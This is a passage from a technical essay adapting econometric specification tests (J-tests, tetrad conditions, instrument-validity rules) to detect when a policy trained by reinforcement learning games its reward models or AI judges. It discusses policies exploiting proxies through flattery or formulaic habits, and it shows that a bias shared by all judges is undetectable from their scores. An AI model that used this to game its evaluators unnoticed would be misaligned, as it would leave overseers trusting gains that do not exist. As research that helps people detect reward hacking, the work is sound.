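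Fu and Green apply the same kind of test to a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman on attitudes to immigrants. Canvassers held either a full persuasive conversation or a shorter one, and surveys measured respondents' attitudes and their views on immigration policy. The full conversation raised the attitude measure by 0.383 and the policy measure by 0.635, while the shorter one raised them by 0.231 and 0.364. The effect on policy views was therefore 1.66 times the effect on attitudes for the full conversation and 1.58 times for the shorter one. With two outcomes and two treatments, the test has one restriction, that these ratios are equal, and it did not come close to rejecting it (p = 0.92). However, both estimates for the shorter conversation were only slightly larger than their standard errors, so the test could have missed a large difference between the ratios.

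The canvassing model assumes that a conversation changes the survey answers only by changing the underlying opinion. Respondents would violate this assumption if they connected the survey with the canvasser and answered to please. In training, a policy violates the corresponding assumption if it raises a proxy's score without raising quality. The test detects this only if the effect changes the ratios.

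The ratios can also change without any gaming. A judge that marks out of ten and gives the starting policy an average of 8 can show a gain of at most 2, so its gains will level off while those of an unbounded reward model continue. Fu and Green recommend measures that add up many small items. In their simulations with yes-or-no items, the total became closer to linear in the underlying outcome as the number of items rose from 5 to 20. Long rubrics already add up many items, so they suit the test better than a single overall mark.

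Small gains cause a different problem. When quality has hardly changed, they provide little information about the scales, as with the weak instruments in the tutoring example. Using many checkpoints also makes the weight matrix large. Four proxies at ten checkpoints leave 27 restrictions, but the analyst has to estimate 820 separate variances and covariances, far too many for 100 prompts. A few widely spaced checkpoints are likely to work better.

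Developers who have calibrated scales can hold them fixed across checkpoints. That leaves T(K − 1) restrictions, K − 1 more than with free scales, and the extra restrictions test the calibration.

### Comparing how scores vary together

The remaining approach uses the covariances between proxies across responses, and needs no starting policy or average gain. The idea dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman used school marks to argue that a single general ability explained why pupils who did well in Classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics.

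Developers would draw two responses per prompt from the current policy and, for each reward proxy, subtract one response's score from the other's. Without this step, differences between prompts could dominate the covariances. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts with four responses each, in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated its value for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

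Suppose that each score difference equals $\lambda_k q+e_k$, where q is the difference in quality and the errors $e_k$ are independent of quality and of each other. The covariance between proxies k and l is then

$$\sigma_{kl}=\lambda_k\lambda_l\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

K proxies have K(K − 1)/2 covariances. The variance of q can serve as the unit, which leaves K unknown values of λ, and each proxy's own variance only determines the size of its error. The number of restrictions is

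$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}-K=\frac{K(K-3)}{2}$$

Three proxies therefore leave no restrictions to test, four leave two, and six leave nine. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* (Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, 2008) proves a general formula that gives the same counts for one hidden variable. With two hidden variables, four proxies leave no restrictions and five leave only one.

For four proxies, the restrictions are the *tetrad conditions*:

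$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}=\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}=\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$$

Each product contains every λ once and the variance of q twice, so all three must be equal. If the variance of q is 1 and the values of λ are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each product is 0.504. Changing a proxy's scale multiplies all three products by the same number, so the conditions can be checked without calibrating the proxies.

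Suppose proxies 1 and 2 measure accuracy, proxies 3 and 4 measure readability, and the two qualities have a correlation of 0.5. Each covariance between an accuracy proxy and a readability proxy is then half as large as before. The first product is still 0.504, but the other two fall to 0.126, so the only equality that still holds is the one between those two. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) gives this pattern as the general rule for two hidden causes with two measures each.

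The tetrad conditions also assume that each measure is linear in the hidden variable. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conditions can fail when two of the measures depend on the square of the hidden variable, even though that variable explains every correlation. Suppose the hidden variable is standard normal, all four measures have a slope of 1, and two of them also contain half its square. One of the three products of covariances is then 1.5 and the other two are 1, whereas the conditions require all three to be equal. Two judges whose scores flatten out at the top of their scales could cause a false alarm in this way. The paper's generalised test first transforms two measures so that they respond to the hidden variable as a third does. It then checks whether the two transformed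 measures and the third have the same average at each value of the fourth.

A panel of AI judges may fail a covariance test before any training. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tests a stricter model in which every judge has the same scale, so all covariances between judges should be equal. The data rejected this model for both a panel of human raters and a panel of AI models from six providers. Unequal scales alone could have caused the rejections, and the tetrad conditions allow for them, so the result does not show that either panel would fail a tetrad test. It is still a good reason to run any covariance test on the starting policy first, because if the panel already fails there, a later rejection is weak evidence of over-optimisation.

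### Using some proxies as instruments for another

The tetrad conditions are closely related to the tutoring example, in which a voucher and a letter gave two estimates of one slope. Bollen (2018), in *Model Implied Instrumental Variables (MIIVs)*, explains how to put a model with a hidden variable into that form. If proxy 1 sets the unit, its score is $r_1=q+e_1$, so quality is $q=r_1-e_1$. Substituting this into the equation for proxy 2 gives

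$$r_2=\lambda_2r_1+(e_2-\lambda_2e_1)$$

The equation no longer contains the hidden variable, but an ordinary regression would still be biased because $r_1$ contains the error $e_1$, which also appears in the brackets. Proxies 3 and 4 can serve as instruments because they correlate with $r_1$ through quality and, under the model, are unrelated to either error.

Each instrument gives its own estimate of λ₂:

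$$\frac{\sigma_{23}}{\sigma_{13}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sigma_{24}}{\sigma_{14}}$$

In the example with one hidden quality, the two estimates are 0.72/0.80 and 0.63/0.70, both 0.9. Setting the estimates equal and cross-multiplying gives $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}=\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$, which is a tetrad condition. The Sargan test of whether both instruments are valid therefore tests that condition.

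With K proxies, each equation has K − 2 instruments and one unknown slope, so it has K − 3 degrees of freedom. The restrictions in different equations overlap. For example, four proxies give three equations with one degree of freedom each, but only two of the three restrictions are independent.

Bollen simulates 1,000 observations of six measures, three for each of two hidden variables, and then fits a model with only one hidden variable. For the two remaining measures of the first variable, the Sargan statistics are 0.6 and 1.0, well below the threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom. For the three measures of the second variable, they are 247, 264 and 274. The first group's estimated slopes stay close to their true value of 1, while the second group's fall to about 0.4. A panel that mixed accuracy judges with readability judges should produce a similar pattern.

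That example has a large sample and a severe error, whereas Kirby and Bollen (2009), in *Using Instrumental Variable (IV) Tests to Evaluate Model Specification*, simulated milder errors in samples of 50 to 1,000. They compared five versions of the test, and Sargan's original came closest to the intended 5% rate of false alarms. No version rejected more than 20% of the faulty equations with 50 observations, but every version rejected more than 75% with 1,000. They advise using all the instruments that a model implies when the aim is to test it, because a smaller set generally makes the test less sensitive. This advice seems to conflict with Woutersen's simulations, in which surplus conditions reduced the test's power. Whether discarding conditions helps probably depends on whether the discarded ones are false, which a developer cannot know beforehand.

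These tests examine one equation at a time. Bollen, Kolenikov and Bauldry (2013), in *Model-Implied Instrumental Variable—Generalized Method of Moments (MIIV-GMM) Estimators*, combine the equations into a GMM system, which gives a J-test for the whole model or any subset of it. *A unified model-implied instrumental variable approach for structural equation modeling* extends the method to ordered categories and yes-or-no scores, so it can be used with judges that grade on a short scale or pass or fail a response. Its tests perform worse when the instruments are weak, which may well happen late in training if the policy's responses become so alike that their quality hardly varies.

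### Which version detects which failure

The covariance version can't detect an error that affects only one proxy, so it is a poor check on its own. Suppose only one proxy starts to reward flattery. If flattery is unrelated to quality, it only adds to that proxy's error variance, which the model leaves free. If flattery rises and falls with quality, it changes the proxy's λ, which is also free. The tetrad conditions hold in both cases. Sunkavalli makes the same point about an outside measurement with its own bias.

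A comparison of gains can detect flattery that inflates a single proxy, so it suits monitoring a training run. The covariance version is more useful before training, for checking whether the proxies measure the same quality. Comparing ratios is the fallback when no trustworthy scale is available.

| Version | Main assumptions | Minimum needed | Restrictions | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
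| Sizes of gains | Scales from the starting policy still hold | 2 proxies | K − 1 | Some proxies' gains are larger or smaller than the others' |
| Ratios across checkpoints | Each proxy responds to quality at a constant rate, and quality changes measurably | 2 proxies and 2 checkpoints | (K − 1)(T − 1) | One proxy's gain grows or shrinks relative to another's during training |
| Covariances | One hidden quality, straight-line relationships, independent errors | 4 proxies | K(K − 3)/2 | The proxies measure more than one quality, or some of them have errors in common |

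## What does a rejection show, and can it name the faulty proxy?

In the example with four proxies and 100 prompts, the calibrated gains were 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.80, and J was 13.66, above the threshold of 7.81. This result shows only that no single gain fits all four proxies. Developers will probably suspect that the policy has learned to exploit the fourth proxy, and they may be right, but several other faults could produce the same result.

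Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, distinguish two ways a model can be wrong. It is *statistically* misspecified if no value of its parameters fits the data, and *econometrically* misspecified if it is wrong about how the data relate to the quantity of interest. A statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but a model can fit the data and still be econometrically misspecified, as in the tutoring example with free practice exams. A rejection is evidence that the model does not fit. Unless it is a false alarm, which happens 5% of the time when the model is correct, at least one of the developers' assumptions about scores and quality is false. These include the scales, the straight-line relationship between score and quality, and the assumption that all the proxies measure the same thing.

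Kiviet describes the same ambiguity in economics, where researchers with a significant result may blame the instruments, the model or both.

### Conflicts without gaming

A wrong scale multiplies a proxy's gain by a constant. If the fourth proxy's scale is too small by a factor of 1.6, a true gain of 0.50 appears as 0.80. Developers can check for a wrong scale by scoring responses from a weaker model than the starting policy. A proxy with a wrong scale will overstate the drop in quality by the same factor of 1.6, while one that the policy has learned to exploit should measure the drop correctly, because the weaker model has not learned to exploit it.

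Saturation makes a proxy's gain too small. Sunkavalli analysed human ratings of stories on a five-point scale and found that one rater gave 62% of the stories the top mark. That rater's scores for those stories could not rise even if the stories improved. Suppose a judge that saturates in this way shows a gain of 0.50 while three others correctly show 0.80. J is then 13.5, almost the same as in the original example, although the policy has exploited nothing.

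If saturation is the cause, the gap should be largest on prompts where the starting policy already did well. To check, developers can sort the prompts by the quality of the starting responses. They should measure that quality on different responses from the ones used to compute the gains. Otherwise, prompts whose starting scores were high by chance would seem to get worse, and those whose scores were low by chance would seem to improve.

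Proxies can also conflict because they measure different qualities. Suppose training makes a model answer more requests in full, including some it should refuse. A helpfulness score might rise by 0.8 while a harmlessness score falls by 0.2, and both could be accurate. If the developers value the two qualities equally, true reward rises by the average of the two changes, 0.3. Both proxies then count as misspecified even though each works as intended.

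Pooling the two scores would make things worse, because GMM weights proxies by precision rather than importance. If the errors are independent and the harmlessness score has four times the variance of the other score, it gets a weight of 0.2. The estimated gain is then 0.60, twice the true gain.

In economics, the J-test can similarly reject when the instruments are all valid but estimate different effects. In the tutoring example, the voucher gave an estimate of 3 exam points per hour of tutoring, while the letter gave an estimate of 1. Both instruments could be valid if tutoring helps some students more than others. The voucher may have attracted struggling students, who gain 3 points an hour, while the letter may have attracted students who were already doing well, who gain 1. J would still be 8.0, so the test would reject even though both instruments were valid.

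Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments*, note that valid instruments can look invalid when people choose their treatment based on how much they expect to benefit. Andrews and colleagues add that the choice of weights then determines which average of the different effects the analyst estimates.

The same thing can happen with reward proxies that cover different prompts. An automatic check might score only programming tasks while a judge scores every task. If the policy has improved mostly at programming, the check will show a larger gain than the judge, even though both are accurate on the prompts they cover. This is easy to avoid by comparing gains only on prompts that every proxy can score.

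### Two panels that failed before any training

Sunkavalli's results suggest that such conflicts may be common even without optimisation. The study tests whether the covariances between judges are equal by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. It compares this ratio with a threshold that simulated panels with equal covariances exceed 5% of the time.

| Panel | Items | Statistic | Threshold |
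|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 431 stories | 0.589 | 0.247 |
| Six AI judges | 499 answers to mathematics and science questions | 0.175 | 0.064 |

Both panels failed clearly. The AI judges came from different providers, so their failure was not simply due to using several versions of one company's model.

Because the correct answers were known, Sunkavalli could also estimate how strongly each AI judge's score responded to correctness. The coefficients ranged from 0.324 to 0.870. Without calibration, a true gain of 0.60 would appear as 0.19 on the least responsive judge and 0.52 on the most responsive. With 100 prompts and the variances of the four-proxy example, that difference is more than three standard errors, so a real improvement could by itself make the J-test reject.

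Sunkavalli divided each judge's scores by its coefficient, but this did not fix the panel, and the statistic rose to 0.343. The division equalised the judges' responses to quality, but it also magnified the error that judges with small coefficients share with the rest of the panel. Unequal scales therefore do not fully explain this panel's failure.

Neither of the two real panels tested so far has passed the J-test, and two are too few to estimate how often a good panel would pass. Still, the test will probably reject when developers run it on uncalibrated AI judges.

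The choice of answers to grade can matter as much as the choice of judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard measure of how consistently the checklist items rank the answers was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free verdicts (0.5231). In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

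J is a different statistic, but it too depends on the items as well as the proxies. A panel that passes on easy prompts before training may fail on hard ones later, even if the proxies haven't changed and the policy isn't gaming them. Developers should therefore use the same kinds of prompts both times.

### A significant conflict can be tiny

Suppose that three of four proxies agree exactly and the other shows a gain larger by 0.01. With a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, as before, but a million prompts instead of 100, J is

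$$J=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times\left(3\times0.0025^2+0.0075^2\right)}{0.5}=150$$

This J is far above the threshold of 7.81 and more than ten times the 13.66 in the original example. Yet the gap is one-thirtieth as large and would rarely justify stopping a training run.

For any fixed conflict between the proxies, J grows without limit as the sample grows. Real proxies almost never agree exactly, so a large enough sample practically guarantees a rejection. Andrews and colleagues suggest that many economists expect their own models to be at least slightly wrong, and regard a failure to reject as a sign of too little data.

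Dividing J by the number of prompts gives a rough measure of size. It is 0.137 in the original example and 0.00015 with a million prompts. A more useful number is the gap between one proxy and the average of the other three, with a confidence interval:

| Prompts | J | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.66 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 |

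Developers could decide before training that a gap below, say, 0.10 doesn't matter, and pause only when the whole interval lies above that value. They would then investigate the result from 100 prompts and ignore the result from a million prompts.

### How much the choice of weights can change the estimate

J also measures how far an analyst can move the estimated gain by choosing different weights. Andrews and colleagues prove this for conflicts about as large as sampling error. The result is exact when the conditions are linear in the parameter and the covariance matrix is known, as in the four-proxy example.

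Let $\hat\theta$ be the most precise estimate and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error. Suppose the analyst accepts any estimate with a standard error up to $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ times as large. The estimates available by changing the GMM weights are then exactly those in the interval

$$\hat\theta\pm\tau\sqrt J\,\hat\sigma$$

If J is zero, all the proxies show the same gain, so the weights make no difference. The larger J is, the more the estimated gain depends on the weights.

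In the example, $\hat\theta$ is 0.575, $\hat\sigma$ is 0.079 and $\sqrt J$ is 3.70. If the analyst accepts 10% more variance, τ is 0.316 and the analyst can report any gain from 0.48 to 0.67. To reach 0.67, the analyst gives the fourth proxy about 55% of the weight instead of 25%. Dropping that proxy gives 0.50 and raises the variance by only 7%. An analyst could defend either choice, and the standard errors would hardly differ.

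The same theorem implies that, for any proposed value of the true gain, an analyst can find weights that put the estimate at least about $\sqrt J$ standard errors away from it. Here $\sqrt J$ is 3.70, well above the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. An analyst who is free to choose the weights could therefore "reject" any proposed gain, even the correct one.

This freedom can exist even when the J-test doesn't reject. With four proxies, a J of 5 is below the threshold of 7.81, but its square root is 2.24, which is above 1.96. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for six papers in the *American Economic Review*. The test rejected a model at the 5% level in only one, but $\sqrt J$ exceeded 1.96 in three.

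They recommend that researchers report J even if they have no interest in the test. Developers who use reward proxies should also fix the weights before they see the gains. The interval describes only the estimates that these four proxies can produce, so the true gain could lie outside it if all four share an error.

### Dropping one proxy at a time

The obvious way to look for the faulty proxy is to remove each one in turn and recompute J for the other three. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold is 5.99.

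| Dropped proxy | Its gain | J for the other three | Fall in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12.16 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 12.85 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 11.25 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 13.50 |

Only the removal of the fourth proxy restores agreement.

The *difference-in-J test* uses the fall in J when some conditions are dropped to test whether those conditions are valid, assuming the remaining ones are. If the dropped conditions are valid, the fall follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each dropped condition. Both values of J should use the same estimate of the covariance matrix, because otherwise the difference can be negative.

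Dropping the fourth proxy lowers J by 13.50, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one added proxy. A sound proxy would produce a fall this large only about twice in 10,000 samples. When the proxies have equal variances and correlations, the fall in J equals the gap between the dropped proxy and the average of the others, measured in standard errors and then squared. For the fourth proxy, the gap is 0.30 and its standard error is 0.082, which gives 13.50.

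Developers who try all four proxies and report the largest fall should use a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% risk of a false positive among the four tests raises the threshold from 3.84 to 6.24, and the fall for the fourth proxy still exceeds it.

The test is valid only if the proxies the analyst assumes to be valid, here the other three, really are valid. Their J of 0.16 shows that they agree with each other, but they could still be wrong. Kiviet asks analysts to state their untestable assumption, which here is that at least one particular proxy, or some combination of them, is sound.

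### The same gains with a different culprit

Suppose the first three proxies are reward models trained on the choices of raters who liked long answers, and the fourth automatically checks whether the answer is correct. During training, the policy has learned to give shorter, more accurate answers. The true gain is 0.80. The check measures it correctly, but the three reward models understate it by about 0.30 because they penalise brevity.

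All the numbers in the previous table stay the same. Dropping the fourth proxy still lowers J to 0.16, but it now removes the only sound proxy and leaves three that give the same wrong answer.

More data would not help, because the problem is one of counting. Each proxy's expected gain is the true gain plus that proxy's error:

$$E[\bar d_k]=\Delta+e_k\qquad\text{for }k=1,\dots,4$$

These four equations have five unknowns, the true gain Δ and four errors. For any value of Δ, some set of errors fits the data perfectly. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for instruments in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*. With p instruments there are p equations and p + 1 unknowns, so no method can find the true effect without restrictions on the errors.

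If the four proxies split evenly, with gains of 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80, J is 18. Removing any one proxy lowers it to 12, still above the threshold of 5.99, while removing either matching pair lowers it to zero. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

In this case, the difference-in-J test can mislead. J falls by 6 whichever proxy the developers remove, which is above the threshold of 3.84, so four separate tests would find each of the four proxies faulty. But each test assumes that the other three are sound, and their J of 12 shows that they cannot all be. Developers should check that the remaining proxies agree before they interpret a fall in J.

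### Assumptions that allow a choice

Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption from outside the scores. The most direct is that one particular proxy is sound. If developers trust the first proxy, they can conclude that the fourth overstates the gain by 0.30, but if they trust the fourth, they can conclude that the other three understate it by about 0.30. Either conclusion holds no matter how many proxies disagree with the trusted one.

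This assumption is most plausible for mathematics or programming tasks with thorough automatic checks, where the policy can hardly pass without solving the task. It is much less plausible for an AI judge that developers trust only because it is the strongest available, since such a judge can still be biased on the unusual responses that training produces.

Developers who cannot name a sound proxy might assume that most of their proxies are sound. Kang, Zhang and colleagues studied a similar assumption in *Mendelian randomisation*, where researchers use genetic variants as instruments. A variant that affects body weight, for example, can help to estimate the effect of weight on health, but it is invalid if it also affects health in some other way. Researchers often can't rule this out because they don't know all of a gene's functions. Kang and colleagues proved that if fewer than half of the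 instruments are invalid, the data determine the effect, even if nobody knows which ones are invalid.

At most one value of the true gain can agree with more than half of the proxies. If two values did, their majorities would share at least one proxy. That proxy has only one expected gain, so the two values would have to be the same.

With four proxies, a majority is at least three. In the original example, the first three agree, so the fourth is faulty. If the proxies split evenly, no three agree, and the developers learn that the majority assumption is false.

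The majority rule is most believable when developers train against one proxy and keep several others out of the objective, especially if they built those others from different data and by different methods. They then have reason to suspect the proxy they trained against. Near-copies in the panel make the rule much less believable. If developers add two slightly altered versions of the fourth proxy, three proxies show a gain of about 0.50 and three show about 0.80, so there is no longer a majority, even though the developers have learned almost nothing new about quality.

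A weaker assumption is that the sound proxies form a *plurality*, meaning they outnumber any group of faulty proxies with the same error. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying the effect when nothing else distinguishes the valid instruments.

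Suppose five proxies show gains of 0.50, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.10. Under the plurality rule, the true gain is 0.50, even though three of the five proxies are faulty. If the 0.70 were 0.90, the rule would fail because 0.50 and 0.90 would tie. If all three faulty proxies showed 0.90, the rule would give a clear but wrong answer.

The plurality rule is therefore believable when faulty proxies are likely to fail in different ways. For instance, if one reward model overvalues confident wording and another overvalues lists, they are unlikely to err by exactly the same amount. The rule is a poor choice for a panel of judges that all favour long answers, because their errors may well be similar.

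In a finite sample, the analyst also has to decide how close two gains must be to count as equal. Guo and colleagues let each instrument "vote" for those with estimates close to its own, and keep the ones with the most votes. Their default cut-off depends on the sample size, and in the example with 100 prompts it would be about 4.3 standard errors. The fourth proxy is at most 3.2 standard errors from any other, so all four would vote for each other and none would be flagged. A variant that uses the number of instruments instead of the sample size has a cut-off of about 2.4 standard errors, and would flag the fourth proxy. The J-test rejects in either case, so an analyst can be confident that the proxies conflict even though the choice of cut-off determines whether the fourth is identified as the faulty one.

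Donald Andrews (1999), in *Consistent Moment Selection Procedures for Generalized Method of Moments Estimation*, offers a more systematic way to search. His criteria reward a set of conditions for being large and penalise it for a high J. One of them, modelled on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), chooses the set that minimises

$$J-(\text{number of conditions}-\text{number of parameters})\times\ln N$$

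For the original four proxies, the full set scores −0.2 and the first three score −9.1. No other set scores below −4.6, so the criterion drops the fourth proxy. When the proxies split evenly into two agreeing pairs, the pairs tie at −4.6.

As the sample grows, the probability that the BIC version selects the correct set approaches one. A similar criterion modelled on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) lacks this property. He also considers testing downward, which starts with all the conditions and removes more and more until some set passes the J-test.

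These procedures automate the search but don't make it safer. Kang, Guo and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires a version of the plurality rule. If three proxies share an error and one is sound, the criterion will select the three faulty ones, and more data will make that mistake more likely.

### Estimating the gain without naming a culprit

To decide whether to continue training, developers may only need to know whether the policy has improved, not which proxy is faulty. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that requires only a limit on the number of invalid instruments.

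Suppose at most one of four proxies is faulty. The developers leave out each proxy in turn and use the other three to compute a confidence interval for the gain. At least one of these four sets contains only sound proxies, so its interval is reliable. The developers don't know which set that is, so they combine all four intervals into one range.

They can shorten the range by discarding sets that fail a J-test. To keep the overall error risk at 5%, they might run that test at the 1% level and compute 96% confidence intervals. In the original example, every set of three that includes the fourth proxy fails, so only the set of the first three proxies remains.

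| Most proxies that may be faulty | Range for gains of 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.80 | Range for gains of 0.50, 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | No set passes |
| 2 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 1.01 | 0.29 to 1.01 |

In the middle column, the range changes little until the developers allow for three faulty proxies. They then have to consider each proxy alone, and the J-test can't check a single proxy. With an even split, no set of three proxies passes, which is strong evidence that at least two are faulty.

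All the ranges in the table lie above zero, so developers who trust the calibration can conclude that the policy has improved if at least one of the four proxies is sound, even without knowing which one. If all four may be faulty, the scores do not bound the true gain from above or below.

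## Is the test powerless when all the proxies share a bias?

The test cannot detect a bias that is exactly the same in every proxy. Suppose the policy in the four-proxy example has picked up a habit, such as restating the question before answering it, that inflates every proxy's gain by 0.30. The gains rise from 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.80 to 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 1.10, and the estimate rises from 0.575 to 0.875. Each gain is as far from the estimate as before, so J is still 13.66. The test still rejects because of the fourth proxy, and the result is the same with or without the extra 0.30.

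But real proxies will rarely have exactly the same bias. When their biases differ, the test can detect the differences, and its power depends on how large they are relative to the noise.

### Why a shared bias leaves J unchanged

When the moment conditions conflict, J follows a *non-central* chi-square distribution in large samples. This distribution has the usual l − p degrees of freedom and a *non-centrality parameter*, which is zero when the conditions agree. The parameter adds to the average of J, so a larger value means more power.

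Let δ be $\sqrt N$ times the average of the moment conditions at the true parameter value. For reward proxies, the condition for proxy k averages to that proxy's systematic error $e_k$, so δ is $\sqrt N$ times the list of errors. The non-centrality parameter is

$$\delta' S^{-1/2}(I-P)S^{-1/2}\delta,\qquad P=H(H'H)^{-1}H',\qquad H=S^{-1/2}G$$

Multiplying δ by $S^{-1/2}$ expresses the errors relative to the noise. The projection P keeps the part of the errors that a change in θ could also produce, and I − P keeps the rest. Raising θ by 0.1 lowers every $d_k-\theta$ by 0.1, so G, the matrix of derivatives, is a column of −1s.

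Nobody appears to have published the next step for reward proxies, but it takes only a line of algebra. If every proxy has the same error c, then δ equals $-\sqrt N\,c\,G$, and therefore

$$(I-P)S^{-1/2}\delta=-\sqrt N\,c\,(I-P)H=-\sqrt N\,c\,(H-H)=0$$

The non-centrality parameter is zero however large c is. Increasing the sample size only multiplies that zero, so a million prompts give no more power than a hundred. If the proxies have no other faults, the test rejects in 5% of samples, which is its normal false-alarm rate.

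When the proxies have equal variances and correlations, as in the example, P simply replaces each error with the average error $\bar e$. The non-centrality parameter becomes

$$\frac{N\sum_k(e_k-\bar e)^2}{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}$$

and the estimated gain is wrong by $\bar e$. J therefore depends on how the errors differ, and the estimate depends on their average. With 100 prompts and the usual variance and correlation, some possible errors have these effects:

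| Errors of the four proxies | Error in the estimated gain | Non-centrality | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.075 | 13.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.15, −0.15, 0.15, −0.15 | 0 | 18 | 0.96 |

The test is most likely to reject in the last row, where the estimate is right, and least likely in the first row, where the estimate has the largest error.

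The result does not rely on the large-sample approximation, and the bias need not be constant. Solving for the best θ and substituting it back gives

$$J=N\,(C\bar d)'\,(C\hat S C')^{-1}\,(C\bar d)$$

where $\bar d$ is the list of gains and C turns it into K − 1 differences, such as each proxy's gain minus the first proxy's. With a centred weight matrix, J depends on the data only through these differences, prompt by prompt. Anything that all the proxies add to the same prompt cancels exactly, even if it is zero on most prompts and very large on a few. Uncentred weights don't help, because the uncentred J is a function of the centred one.

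Changing the weights on the proxies doesn't remove c from the estimate either, because the weights sum to one and so every weighted average of the gains includes all of c. Tests that compare ratios across checkpoints have the same limitation, because each checkpoint has its own unknown gain, which absorbs any bias the proxies share at that checkpoint.

### Forty years of the same result in econometrics

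A good test should become nearly certain to detect any fixed fault as the sample grows. Newey proved in *Generalized Method of Moments Specification Testing* (1985) that the power of tests based on a finite set of moment conditions does not approach one for some directions of misspecification. He also showed that all such tests with the maximum degrees of freedom are equivalent in large samples. Developers who replaced J with another general-purpose test of the same conditions would therefore gain no power in large samples.

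Alastair Hall's textbook *Generalized Method of Moments* (2005) explains the gap by splitting the moment conditions into two parts. GMM solves p combinations of the conditions exactly, which Hall's encyclopedia article on the method (2009) calls the *identifying restrictions*. The estimate uses the information in these, and J uses the information in the rest, the overidentifying restrictions. For four proxies with equal variances and correlations, the identifying restriction is that their errors average zero. J depends only on the overidentifying restrictions, which are that their errors are equal.

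Those results concern small violations, which are modelled as shrinking as the sample grows. Guggenberger (2012), in *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions*, studied violations of fixed size in the linear instrumental-variables model and characterised those the test may miss however large the sample. Kiviet replied that the test eventually detects every violation if the analyst has correctly assumed p of the conditions to be valid. For reward proxies, this could mean trusting one of them, which rules out a shared bias from the start. The test's success under that assumption is therefore not evidence against a shared bias.

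Sueishi (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, shows that the problem extends beyond J and GMM to any model that restricts the data more than estimation requires. A small departure from such a model splits into two perpendicular parts. Only one part can bias the most precise estimator in large samples, and *locally unbiased* tests can have power only against the other. A test is locally unbiased if it rejects a slightly false model at least as often as a true one.

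Sueishi illustrates this with simulations of 500 observations and two instruments, in which the true effect is 1.5:

| Instruments | Average estimate | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | J-test rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valid | 1.501 | 94.3% | 6.1% |
| One valid, one invalid and unrelated to the treatment | 1.500 | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| Both invalid by the same amount | 1.701 | 0% | 5.7% |

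In the middle row, the invalid instrument barely affects the estimate because it doesn't change the treatment, yet the test rejects almost every time. In the last row, the estimate is 0.2 too high and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contains the true effect, but the test rejects about as often as it does when both instruments are valid.

Passing the test therefore does little to justify further conclusions. Developers might run the J-test first and, if it passes, test whether the gain is above zero. If the true gain is zero, all four proxies share a bias of 0.50, and the other numbers are as in the main example, the J-test passes 95% of the time. The estimated gain is then about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.079, which looks like overwhelming evidence of improvement. In about 95% of such cases, the developers will announce a gain that does not exist. Guggenberger and Kumar found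 the same worst case for instrumental variables in 2012, and Sueishi sketches how it extends to GMM in general.

Sueishi does not conclude that such tests are useless. A rejection does carry information about bias if the analyst believes that the harmful part of a departure tends to come with a detectable part. This belief seems reasonable for reward proxies, since a policy that learns to raise several judges' scores will probably not raise them all equally. However, the scores cannot confirm the belief, and Sueishi points out that even if it is true, a larger J doesn't indicate a larger bias.

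Hall notes that J also has no power against small changes in the parameter over time, and recommends separate tests of whether the parameter is stable. These tests would be little use for comparing checkpoints. The gain is supposed to change during training, so they would reject in every successful run.

### No other statistic from the scores can do better

A developer might hope to find the shared bias with a cleverer analysis of the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. As before, they split each judge's calibrated score into quality, an offset for the prompt and an error that depends on the response: $r_j=q+b_j+e_j$. Now choose any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidate responses to a prompt. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

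$$(q+h)+b_j+(e_j-h)=r_j$$

All the scores stay the same, so every statistic computed from them does too. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether these responses are better by h or every judge overrates them by h. This is true for any number of judges, whether four or a hundred.

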